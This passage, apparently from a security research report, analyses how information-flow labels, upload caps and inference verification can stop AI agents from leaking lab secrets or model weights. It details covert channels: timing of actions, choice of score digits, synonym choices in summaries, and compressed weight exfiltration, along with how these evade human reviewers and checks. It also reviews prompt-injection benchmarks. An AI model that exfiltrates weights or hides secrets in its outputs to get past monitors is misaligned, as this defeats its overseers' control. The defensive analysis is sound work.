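Metere tested the design by building 15 ways to hide data in text, images and sound, and measuring the mutual information between the bits hidden and the bits recovered. After the checkpoint treated the data, the mutual information was zero for every method except one, which used the average brightness of images. The checkpoint could only limit that one, because removing it would have ruined the images. These results don't show that methods outside the 15 would fail. One treatment has a language model rephrase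 the message. This destroys a code based on word choice, but the rephrased message has to keep its meaning, so the agent can still signal through what it decides to report.

### The choice to act at all

Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by deciding whether to send a message. Even a tight limit on the number of messages doesn't prevent this. Suppose the inside agent may publish one fixed sentence a week, at any hour, or stay silent. An observer can distinguish 169 outcomes (168 hours and silence), so the agent can leak up to log₂ 169 ≈ 7.4 bits a week. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take 35 weeks. If the software also fixes the hour, the agent can still leak one bit a week by either publishing the sentence or staying silent.

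Eliminating leaks entirely would require that nothing an outsider can see depends on what the agent decides after reading the secret. Moskowitz and Kang argue that many practical systems can't meet this requirement because they need some response from the secret side. In their example, a public program asks a secret payroll program to calculate wages, then resets the record of hours worked. If the payroll program confirms that it has finished, the timing of the confirmation can leak information. If it doesn't, the public program has to carry on without knowing whether the request arrived. It can keep old versions of the record in case the payroll program is slow, but it will eventually run out of space and may delete hours that nobody has been paid for.

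Restarting the diverging training run has the same problem, because each decision by the inside agent that all staff can see may leak one bit. Letting a member of team A decide helps only if that person sometimes overrules the agent, since someone who always follows its advice passes the bit on. To avoid this leak, the lab could restart the run at a time chosen in advance, but then the agent's diagnosis would have no effect on the restart.

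## Can labels keep model weights inside?

An agent that restarts once a day and leaks one bit per restart would need about 22 billion years to leak the weights of a trillion-parameter model, even at one byte per parameter. The harder problem is that a lab wants to keep the weights secret while showing outsiders text that the model computes from them.

### Copying the weights and using them

Copying the weight file is an explicit flow, so a label can forbid it. Suppose the lab labels the file so that only its inference servers, the machines that run the model, may read it. If someone compresses, encrypts or splits the file, each result keeps the label and the monitor blocks any attempt to send it out. Labels suit this job well because the lab has few copies of the file and rarely needs to send one outside, and most agents can get answers from a server without opening the file.

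Using the model is an information flow too, because different weights would give different answers. So

label(answer) = label(weights) ⊔ label(prompt)

and the monitor would never let a customer see an answer. Noninterference is just as strict. Changing the weights would have to change nothing the customer sees, so a trained model would have to give the same answers as an untrained one.

FIDES avoids the problem by treating the model as public, so the weights don't affect an answer's label. That is reasonable for a company that rents access to someone else's model. But when a lab serves its own secret model, every answer reveals a little about the weights, so the lab is continuously declassifying information about them.

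The lab presumably wants to release only the text this model generates from this prompt. But a piece of the weight file disguised as an answer would get the same label as that text, since both come from a process that has read the weights.

### What the answers give away

Even honest answers can reveal weights exactly if the model is simple enough. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, cite a 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a logistic classifier, which sorts inputs into two groups. A classifier with weights w and a constant b gives an input x the probability p, where

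ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

Each answer that includes p gives one linear equation. A classifier with 100 weights plus a bias term has 101 unknowns, so 101 suitable inputs are enough to recover them all. Nobody can recover all the weights of a large language model this way, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of one using only its public interface.

Distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original's answers, doesn't require the weights. Brown and colleagues note that the copies in earlier studies usually performed much worse than the original. Labels can't prevent distillation because the join of 10,000 public labels is still public, so a model trained on 10,000 public answers would be public too. Landwehr illustrated this problem with the picture of the Statue of Liberty and its caption.

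A lab can instead release less in each answer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, describes two such defences. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also has a smaller model shorten passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the main model writes between tool calls.

To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts of its service. They clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The defences applied only to Claude Fable 5 at the time, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

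### Models trained on restricted data

Training is also a computation, so its result should inherit the labels of its inputs. If team A trains the staff model further on its secret method file, the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) depends on that file. The checkpoint's label should be the join of the labels of the starting model, the training data and any secret training code, which here restricts the checkpoint to team A.

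An agent running on this checkpoint would start every conversation with team A's label, before reading anything, so it couldn't post any message to the staff channel, even one unrelated to team A's data. This is restrictive, but it addresses a gap in Garby and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't protect secrets that a model learned in training. The software shouldn't lower the label just because the model hasn't repeated the file in tests, since a different question might make the model repeat it.

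Labels can become very strict when a lab combines models. If team B trains another copy on its own secret results, and the lab averages the two sets of weights, only people on both teams may use the result, and there might not be any. A lab's main model draws on the methods of many teams, so under these rules nobody could use it without declassification.

The lab can avoid much of this by keeping restricted documents out of training and letting agents read them when needed. The label then applies only to that conversation and whatever the agent saves from it, so other users of the same model are unaffected. If the lab wants to train on restricted data, it should decide before training who will be able to use the model, because it cannot reliably remove one document's influence from the weights afterwards.

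### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights have one great advantage over other secrets, which is their size. A lab can cap the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold them. The shortest possible time for a theft is then

time = size of the secret / permitted rate.

A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of one terabyte.

| Secret | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 1 kilobyte per second |
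|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 32 years |
| Description of a training method | 4 kilobytes | 0.004 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The device that enforces the cap only has to count bytes. It doesn't have to interpret them, identify the program that sent them or determine that program's purpose. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. But the count has to include side channels, such as the timing of messages.

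These times are for an uncompressed copy leaving through one connection. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to about 1.15 bits per parameter with little loss in performance after retraining. If a trillion-parameter model compressed as well, the 32 years would fall to under five. The cap also has to limit the total sent from all copies of the weights. If ten sites each hold a copy and may each send out a megabyte per second, the 12 days become 28 hours.

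A lab can't set the cap arbitrarily low, because the answers it sends to customers have to fit under it. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so a cap of one kilobyte per second allows about 250 tokens per second, enough for only a handful of simultaneous conversations.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes compressing the answers. A weaker model, trained to imitate the strong one, runs both inside and outside the protected servers. The strong model's server sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outside copy reconstructs the full answer. Redwood optimistically suggests 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the same kilobyte per second would carry 80,000 tokens per second. Under the rule for inherited labels, the weaker model is derived from the secret one,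 and a copy of it sits outside the protected servers, so the lab has to choose a model whose loss it could accept.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further with the most capable models by having them send only answers under a small size limit to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. FIDES's yes/no answers limit information in much the same way.

A Redwood Research post gave the general approach a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without that guarantee. The post also notes that an attacker who controls the servers could use the model there, unmonitored, without taking the weights.

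### A cap built into the hardware

The most detailed plan for such a cap comes from a scheme of security levels that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels by the attackers each should usually stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts.
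- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** standard operations by the leading state-level hacking institutions.
- **SL5:** those institutions' top-priority operations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest security level, written with help from security staff at several AI developers. The requirements would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside one building and on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, even to other parts of the lab. AI agents would run experiments outside the enclaves, where they can't read the weights.

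The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the lab needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping outputs small by removing a model's private reasoning from its answers and summarising results inside the enclave. Anything over the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft lists misaligned models that try to copy themselves out as an insider threat, but leaves measures specific to them for a later version.

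### Checking that an answer came from the model

A cap on output may not protect the weights of a popular service, because the service sends out so much text. Rinberg and colleagues consider a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of data each day. An attacker who controlled the servers and was able to use all of this traffic could copy out the weights in about a day. The researchers' defence is to check that each answer is what the model would have written.

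This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later random choices. In one common method, the software picks the token i with the highest value of

ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting that controls how varied the text is, and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. A separate, trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and compare its tokens with the ones sent. Because it already has the finished answer, it can check the tokens in parallel, typically 3–10 times faster than a model writes them.

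Even honest servers can produce different tokens because their chips round numbers slightly differently. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is under this normal variation, and calculate how much information an attacker could still hide within it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they report cutting the information an attacker could steal to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. The one-day theft would then take more than 200 days, so the lab would have time to respond and the stolen model would be older by the time the thief had it.

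The false alarm rate is harder to judge because the paper gives it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at 0.01% per token, a few hundred answers totalling 100,000 tokens would produce about ten false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that this earlier method raised a false alarm on nearly every honest run of 250 answers if a single "dangerous" token was enough to trigger it.

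Their own method combines evidence across answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the software multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ, which is never negative, controls how strongly each answer counts. The software chooses λ before it reads the answer. It runs seven versions of this calculation, with different definitions of a large mismatch, and averages the results.

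If the server is honest, the factor is at most 1 on average. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair or worse. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 200 coins is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The software raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 200. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that the estimate of q is bad, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 1% over an unlimited period. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q, so a lab may have to recalibrate when it changes any of them.

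Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the method detected all 1,000 simulated attacks on each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught every attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but after 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had caught none that leaked 0.030 bits per token.

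At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while stealing a 256-bit key would take about 8,500. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore say their method may slow weight theft enough to matter but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

Both methods check for a tampered server, not a hostile model. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If a hostile agent has read a secret and hides it in its choice of words, the trusted server will calculate the same words and the check will pass. The label on the agent's conversation still limits where those words may go. An agent with permission to open the weight file could leak pieces of it in the same way, so a lab has good reason to refuse that permission.

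### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the large size of the weights helps the defender, because an unusually large transfer stands out and the company can block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that the company might eventually have to move weights and other key assets to networks with no outside connection.

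In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including the limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access, and a list of permitted software. Another control resembles a label. It uses technical rules to prevent anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. This restricts where the weights may be stored, but it doesn't cover everything that a program computes from them.

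The company didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. According to ai.rud.is, the August report listed the same kinds of control but redacted caveats on six of the ten. Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws, and said no leading AI developer had reached that standard.

Anthropic (2026) revised its plans again on 19 October. It had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, it began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

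The measures protect different things, and a lab with all of them would still need to guard its keys and methods separately.

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the weight file | Weights, against copying | What honest answers reveal |
| Inherited label on a checkpoint | Restricted data the model learned | Anything the lab declassifies |
| Label on an agent's conversation | Keys and methods the agent has read | Slow leaks through permitted choices |
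| Cap on outgoing data | Weights, by slowing theft | Keys, methods and other small secrets |
| Inference verification | Weights, against a tampered server | Small secrets and hostile models |
| Shorter or summarised answers | Abilities that others could distil | Whatever the answers still show |

RAND has treated protecting training methods as a separate problem from protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal training methods, in nine categories, and propose five "insight security levels" alongside the levels for weights. One of Anthropic's candidate projects from February was to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and give them extra protection (*Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic instead chose to work on verifying answers and to test an isolated research environment.

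## How much useful work do labels prevent?

Labels can prevent much of an agent's useful work when strict labels gradually spread to data that doesn't need them, a problem called label creep. It is about as old as security labels on shared computers.

### The high-water mark

ADEPT-50 was a time-sharing system for government and military sites that handled classified files. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, explained in 1969 how it labelled new files automatically. For each job, the system kept a record of the highest secrecy level among the files the job had opened, and of all their compartments. Whenever the job opened a file f, the system updated the record:

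level = max(level so far, level of f)

compartments = compartments so far ∪ compartments of f

Any new file the job created got these labels. Weissman called the record the "high-water mark". It never fell during a job, so a lunch menu typed after the job opened a top secret file would also have been labelled top secret.

In ADEPT-50, existing files kept their labels, so a job could write top secret data into an unclassified file, as Denning found. One repair is to raise the label of every file that a job opens, in case the job writes to it. In a standard example, someone writing a confidential report looks up a word in a shared dictionary, and the dictionary becomes confidential. People writing a secret report and then a top secret one also look up words, and the dictionary becomes top secret. Most people can then no longer use it, though nobody has put a secret in it. ADEPT-50 would have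 left the dictionary's label unchanged, but it allowed the leak that Denning found.

### An agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory can accumulate restrictions just as the dictionary did. Suppose an agent loads a single file of notes at the start of every conversation and adds to it at the end. On Monday it reads only public documentation, and the notes stay public. On Tuesday it reads team A's method file and adds a line, so only team A may now read the notes. On Wednesday it reads team B's secret results and adds a reminder about a broken test script, so only people on both teams may now read the notes. If nobody is on both teams, the agent starts Thursday unable to send anything to anyone.

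The lab could label each note separately and load only the notes that suit the job. That would stop label creep, but an agent working for all staff would then lose access to everything it learned while working for team A, including the harmless parts.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. Its example is a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload finished software to one server. Ideally, the key would go only to that server. But if the key enters the agent's conversation, the label-tracking system has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly containing it.

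More precise labels would let agents do more useful work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that an agent could label text by the website it came from, or use labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Both ideas still need research, as does dropping the labels of inputs that didn't affect the output.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most measurements of how much useful work labels prevent come from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel bookings, a bank account and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues count 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker wants the agent to do something else. Each attacked run pairs a user task with an injection task by hiding the attacker's instructions in data that the agent may read. The benchmark then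 checks whether the agent completed each task.

AgentDojo has no labels, so each research team adds its own. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore match those attacks exactly, and a lab couldn't count on such a match.

The table shows how many user tasks each agent finished when it wasn't under attack, and how many attacks got past the label checks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent loop in 2025, on a model that is now outdated. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tests of CaMeL and of Randori, the agent they built in their language LLMbda, and repeated each of the 16 tasks three times. The other results come from *Language-Based Agent Control*, whose tool, ELBA, was first called TypeGuard.

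| Agent | Model | Tasks | Finished, checks off | Finished, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop (2025) | GPT-4o | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES (2025) | GPT-4o | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary loop (2025) | GPT-4o | Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES (2025) | GPT-4o | Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% | 0 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Banking | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
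| Randori | GPT-5.2 | Banking | Not tested | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.4 | Slack | 15 of 21 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 0 of 210 |
| TypeGuard | GPT-5.4 | Slack | 15 of 21 (71%) | 8 of 21 (38%) | 0 of 210 |
| CaMeL, later test | Four models | Slack | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 | 0 of 1,260 |
| TypeGuard, later version | Four models | Slack | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 | 0 of 1,260 |

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. A label can show that the file is untrusted, but not which payment the user intended. The same case occurred in CaMeL's original evaluation.

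### Why the results differ

Labels suit some tasks much better than others. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can know what to do next. This is true of only 5% of the workspace tasks, where FIDES's score fell from 63.5% to 59% when Costa and colleagues turned the checks on. The ordinary loop's score fell from 75% to 37% on the same tasks because it could not keep untrusted text out of its conversation.

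Weak models also fail tasks through their own mistakes. With the checks off, FIDES still finished far fewer banking tasks than the ordinary loop, partly because GPT-4o mixed up the names of variables. GPT-4o also read untrusted data by calling tools it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model of the time, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks.

A better model can't finish a task that the policy forbids, though. In the later TypeGuard test, none of the four models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) finished more than 10 of the 21 Slack tasks with the checks on. Many of these tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow, such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to another user. Some of the lost tasks are therefore ones that a careful lab wouldn't want an agent to do unsupervised.

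How much work labels prevent also depends on the agent's design. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads anything. TypeGuard's model writes a program in Haskell, and a type checker rejects the program if it could do anything outside a permitted set of actions. An accepted program can read some data and then call the model again to write the next program. The first version of TypeGuard did barely better than CaMeL. The later version finished roughly twice as many tasks with the checks on, but took about three times as long to run. Haskell itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the agent also wrote Haskell with the checks off, and the type checker's rejections ended only 7 of 2,688 runs.

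Randori finishes more tasks partly because its plan can endorse untrusted data. The planner writes these endorsements before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, finished runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori's security prevents almost no useful work, since it finished about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. The evidence is thin, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and 16 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. With GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval is 56% to 94% for Randori and 11% to 64% for CaMeL with its checks on, so even these intervals overlap.

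Labels can also make an agent's work worse on tasks that it finishes. In one banking task, the agent is supposed to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The model treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description, and the benchmark counted this as a success. An agent investigating a diverging training run could similarly recommend a restart without opening the method file, and a lab that counted only finished jobs wouldn't notice that the advice had got worse.

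Some rules prevent mistakes without blocking useful work. In another test of TypeGuard's later version, the agent compiled bibliographies but could add only entries that it had fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Over 100 tasks, an ordinary agent with a search tool gave a wrong author, year or identifier in 19 of 1,002 citations. TypeGuard's agent made no such errors in 925 citations and needed about a quarter as many model calls. The rule blocked no useful work because an agent compiling a bibliography has no good reason to invent an entry.

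### Attacks from outside and agents that want to leak

The attack figures are weak evidence about an agent that is itself trying to leak data. AgentDojo's planner tries to help the user, and the attacker can only influence it through text it reads. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that an honest plan for the user's task would never include. For example, the attacker wants a money transfer, but the user has asked for a summary of recent payments. CaMeL and Randori usually defeat such an attack without checking a label, because they write the plan before reading the attacker's text. Writing the plan first would not stop a hostile planner, which would include the transfer in the plan.

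Newer models also ignore many of these attacks on their own. In the later TypeGuard test, both TypeGuard and CaMeL resisted every standard attack even with the label checks off, so a perfect score with the checks on doesn't show that the checks did anything. The same paper's harsher test, in which injected instructions always take over, is better evidence that the checks work. In that test, the agents finished 40% to 48% of users' tasks with the checks on, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 76% with the checks off.

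AgentDojo scores an attack by its visible result, such as a payment to the attacker. An agent that leaked one bit of a secret through its choice between two equally good hotels would therefore get full marks for both usefulness and security.

A lab that distrusts its agent would also need the stricter rule that the agent can't send anything outside after reading a secret. Most of these tests didn't use that rule. TypeGuard comes closest, since it refuses web requests made after the agent has read sensitive data. But its results combine these refusals with others that protect against untrusted data, so they don't show how much useful work the secrecy rule alone would prevent.

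### Can a better arrangement of agents stop the creep?

Dividing work between an outside agent and an inside agent keeps team A's label away from the public tracker. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far such arrangements can go. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, used a simulation that runs no language model. It works as follows:

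1. A task is a random set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which need the results of others.
2. The simulator divides the calls among a group of agents, usually five, and marks some calls as sensitive.
3. An agent that makes a sensitive call gets a high label. It passes that label to any agent it sends information to.
4. Agents remember what they have received, and nothing ever lowers a label.

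The last rule stands in for long-term memory. The measure of lost work is

loss = (tool calls made with a high label) / (all tool calls).

Gregory and colleagues compared nine networks: a star, a ring, a hierarchy, five random networks, and a mesh, in which every agent can contact every other. For each task, they also built an ideal network that directly linked only the pairs of agents that had to exchange results.

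The loss depends on how the agents are connected. For example, four agents might each have one job. The first reads team A's method file and sends it to the second, which writes a diagnosis. The third reads public documentation and sends it to the fourth, which posts a public question. With direct links, only the first two jobs get a high label, and the loss is 2/4. In a star, all messages pass through a coordinator. If the method file goes through first, the coordinator has a high label when the documentation arrives, and it passes that label to the fourth agent. The loss is now 3/4, although the public question has nothing to do with the method file.

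The simulation shows the same effect. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the star lost about 5 percentage points more work than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh matched the ideal. Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between lost work and density (the fraction of possible links that exist) was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. Nine networks is a small sample, but the result makes sense because, with more direct links, fewer messages pass through agents that have already handled secrets.

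Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's memory was separate from the others'. But it adds links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Gregory and colleagues found that some random networks performed nearly as well as the mesh with far fewer links.

Giving the sensitive tools to dedicated agents lowered the loss in every network. An agent that already has a high label loses nothing by reading another secret, so it makes sense to concentrate secrets in a few agents. Some of this gain disappears if those agents still have to send their results through a coordinator. A lab can therefore give all of team A's files to one inside agent and deliver the diagnosis directly to team A.

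No arrangement removed the loss. Even in the ideal network, a call that needs a secret result inherits the secret's label, and so does everything that depends on that call. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system structure alone can't stop label creep and that labs will also need safe ways to lower labels.

Part of the remaining loss comes from how loss is defined. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss can't be less than half, whatever the network. The measure also counts a call as lost merely because its label is high, even though an inside agent may do useful work at team A's level all day. The simulation therefore measures how far labels spread, which is only a rough guide to how many jobs would fail.

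### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tested long research tasks on real lab data. AgentDojo's tasks are short and start with an empty conversation, while a research agent might work for weeks, read hundreds of files from several projects and rely on notes from earlier jobs. The simulation includes memory but has only two labels, so it can't test what happens when a text combines secrets from different teams and nobody is permitted to read it. Tether's tests are closer to a lab's daily work, but they used coding tasks rather than research tasks.

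Short tests probably understate how much useful work labels prevent, because a long investigation could involve thousands of calls. When Gregory and colleagues lengthened their tasks from four calls to 20, with one sensitive call in each task, the gap between the ordinary networks and the ideal one widened.

A lab could get a first estimate by running the label checks on its agents' ordinary work and recording which actions the checks would have refused, without refusing any. This count would somewhat overstate the lost work, because an agent that receives a refusal can often find another way to do the job. To learn how many jobs would fail, the lab would have to enforce the checks.

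## Who may lower a label, and how can that be made safe?

If a lab enforced its label checks without exception, it could publish almost nothing. A benchmark score depends on secret weights, a paper about a training method draws on the method file, and a bug report may describe a fault that appears only in a secret training run. Each of these inherits the label of its most restricted source. So does every answer that the lab's models give to customers. The lab therefore needs a way to lower some of these labels, which is called declassification.

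Ordinary software has the same need. Even a login screen has to release some information about the password, because rejecting a guess reveals that the guess is wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a secret salary database from which someone publishes the average. The hard part is making sure a mechanism built to release the average can't also release one person's salary.

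### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for declassification by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that covers only one of these can be easy to get around. For example, a rule might let a shop's software log up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. This limits what the shop logs but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can ask for different digits each time will have the full 16-digit number after four purchases.

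A rule about what may leave can be exact. Say the secret is a whole number, and its owner is willing to reveal only whether it is odd or even. Write output(s) for what outsiders see when the secret is s. The rule is then

if m and n are both odd or both even, output(m) = output(n).

Noninterference would require the two outputs to match for every m and n, so this rule releases only one bit. For a benchmark score, the rule would require any two models with the same score to lead to the same public web page.

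Such rules restrict information regardless of its form, so a rule that permits the release of an encrypted copy of the method file may also permit the release of the file itself. Two different files always have different encrypted copies under the same key, so mathematically the copy already reveals the whole file. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this problem in delimited release, a scheme in which programmers list the expressions that a program may declassify.

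Declassification rules usually let only a label's owner lower it. If team A owns the label on its method file, neither team B nor an agent can lower it. If a text draws on both teams' secrets, both teams must consent before its label is lowered.

Rules about where a label may be lowered force every release through one place. Information may flow from the secret side to a release program, and from there to the public, but never directly from secret to public. This deliberately breaks Denning's principle that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. The lab can then examine one release program instead of every tool.

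Rules about when information may be released can tie the release to an event, such as a confirmed payment. They can also allow a leak because it is slow. For example, a login screen will eventually reveal any password to someone with unlimited guesses, but guessing a good password takes impractically long.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for checking such rules. The most useful one for a lab is that a permitted release must not hide a forbidden one. For example, a team's approval to publish a chart does not cover the spreadsheet embedded in the file.

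### Robust declassification

Someone who has no authority to release a secret may still be able to influence a release. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a property that rules this out. A system has robust declassification if attackers can't affect what it releases or whether it releases anything, so an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches.

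Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, make this precise for computer programs. Write view(a, s) for what the attacker sees after taking actions a when the secrets are s. Leaving aside runs that never finish, robustness requires that for any secrets s and t, and any actions a and b,

if view(a, s) = view(a, t), then view(b, s) = view(b, t).

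In other words, if one course of action doesn't help the attacker distinguish s from t, no other course of action will.

Myers and colleagues' simplest example is a program that releases z if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether z is released, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what is released. They therefore use integrity labels, and allow a release only if both the decision to release and the value released are trusted. An earlier version of the rule checked only the decision, so an attacker who controlled an earlier step that determined which of two secrets went into z could still choose which one the program released.

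Some releases are supposed to depend on an outsider. For example, a customer who buys one of two confidential reports decides which one the seller reveals. Myers and colleagues let the programmer endorse the customer's choice, which means accepting any choice the customer might make. They call the resulting weaker guarantee qualified robustness.

Robust declassification works well against prompt injection. Suppose an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to name team A's optimiser in the reply. The report is untrusted, so the reply is too, and the software won't declassify the reply.

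### When the agent that drafts the release is the suspect

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* uses the term "robust declassification" for a policy that lets an agent send data anywhere while its context is trusted. Whether the policy is robust depends on whom the lab counts as an attacker. It is robust only if the planner is honest, because a hostile planner could leak data even with no outside text in its context.

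A lab that suspects its agent has to treat everything the agent writes as untrusted, and robust declassification then forbids releasing any of it. The rule blocks a paper the agent drafted, because the agent chose the words, and a score the agent typed, because the agent chose the number. It blocks even an accurate sentence if the agent decided when to publish it.

The lab could endorse the draft, but it would then be accepting whatever the agent might have written instead. That is fine when the agent picks one of two reports that the lab would be willing to publish, provided the lab can tolerate leaking one bit through the choice. Endorsing a page of prose is much harder to justify.

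For each release, the lab should ask how many different messages the agent could have sent that would have passed the check. If there are n, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ n bits about any secret the agent has read.

### What a score or a summary can carry

A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,001). If an agent can freely choose the scores it reports, 26 of them can carry about 259 bits, enough for a 256-bit key. An accomplice who knows the encoding can then recover the key from the published table.

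Wildly wrong scores would attract attention, so the agent might alter only the last digit of each score. Each score would then carry about 3.3 bits, and the agent would need 78 scores. Publishing whole numbers would block this version of the trick but make the scores less precise. The agent would then have to change a score by at least a whole point, which staff are more likely to notice.

Prose can carry far more hidden information. Suppose the agent writes a 300-word summary and, for each word, can choose between two options that a reader would find equally natural. "Began" could signal a 0 and "started" a 1. The summary could then carry 300 bits, enough for the whole key. One choice per word is a generous assumption, but even with one choice every five words, the agent would need only five summaries.

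This means that a limit on each release isn't enough. A lab that allowed ten bits per release would approve all 26 scores, just as the shop would log each group of four digits. The lab has to keep one running total for every agent that has read the same secret:

total ≤ log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ

where nᵢ is the number of alternatives the agent had in release i. The total should include scores, summaries, bug reports and anything else the accomplice can see.

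It also means careful reading won't find the leak. A reviewer from team A would check whether the summary reveals the training method, and would approve any of its 2³⁰⁰ versions with the same meaning. If the agent encrypts the key before encoding it in the word choices, their pattern will look random, as it might in an innocent text.

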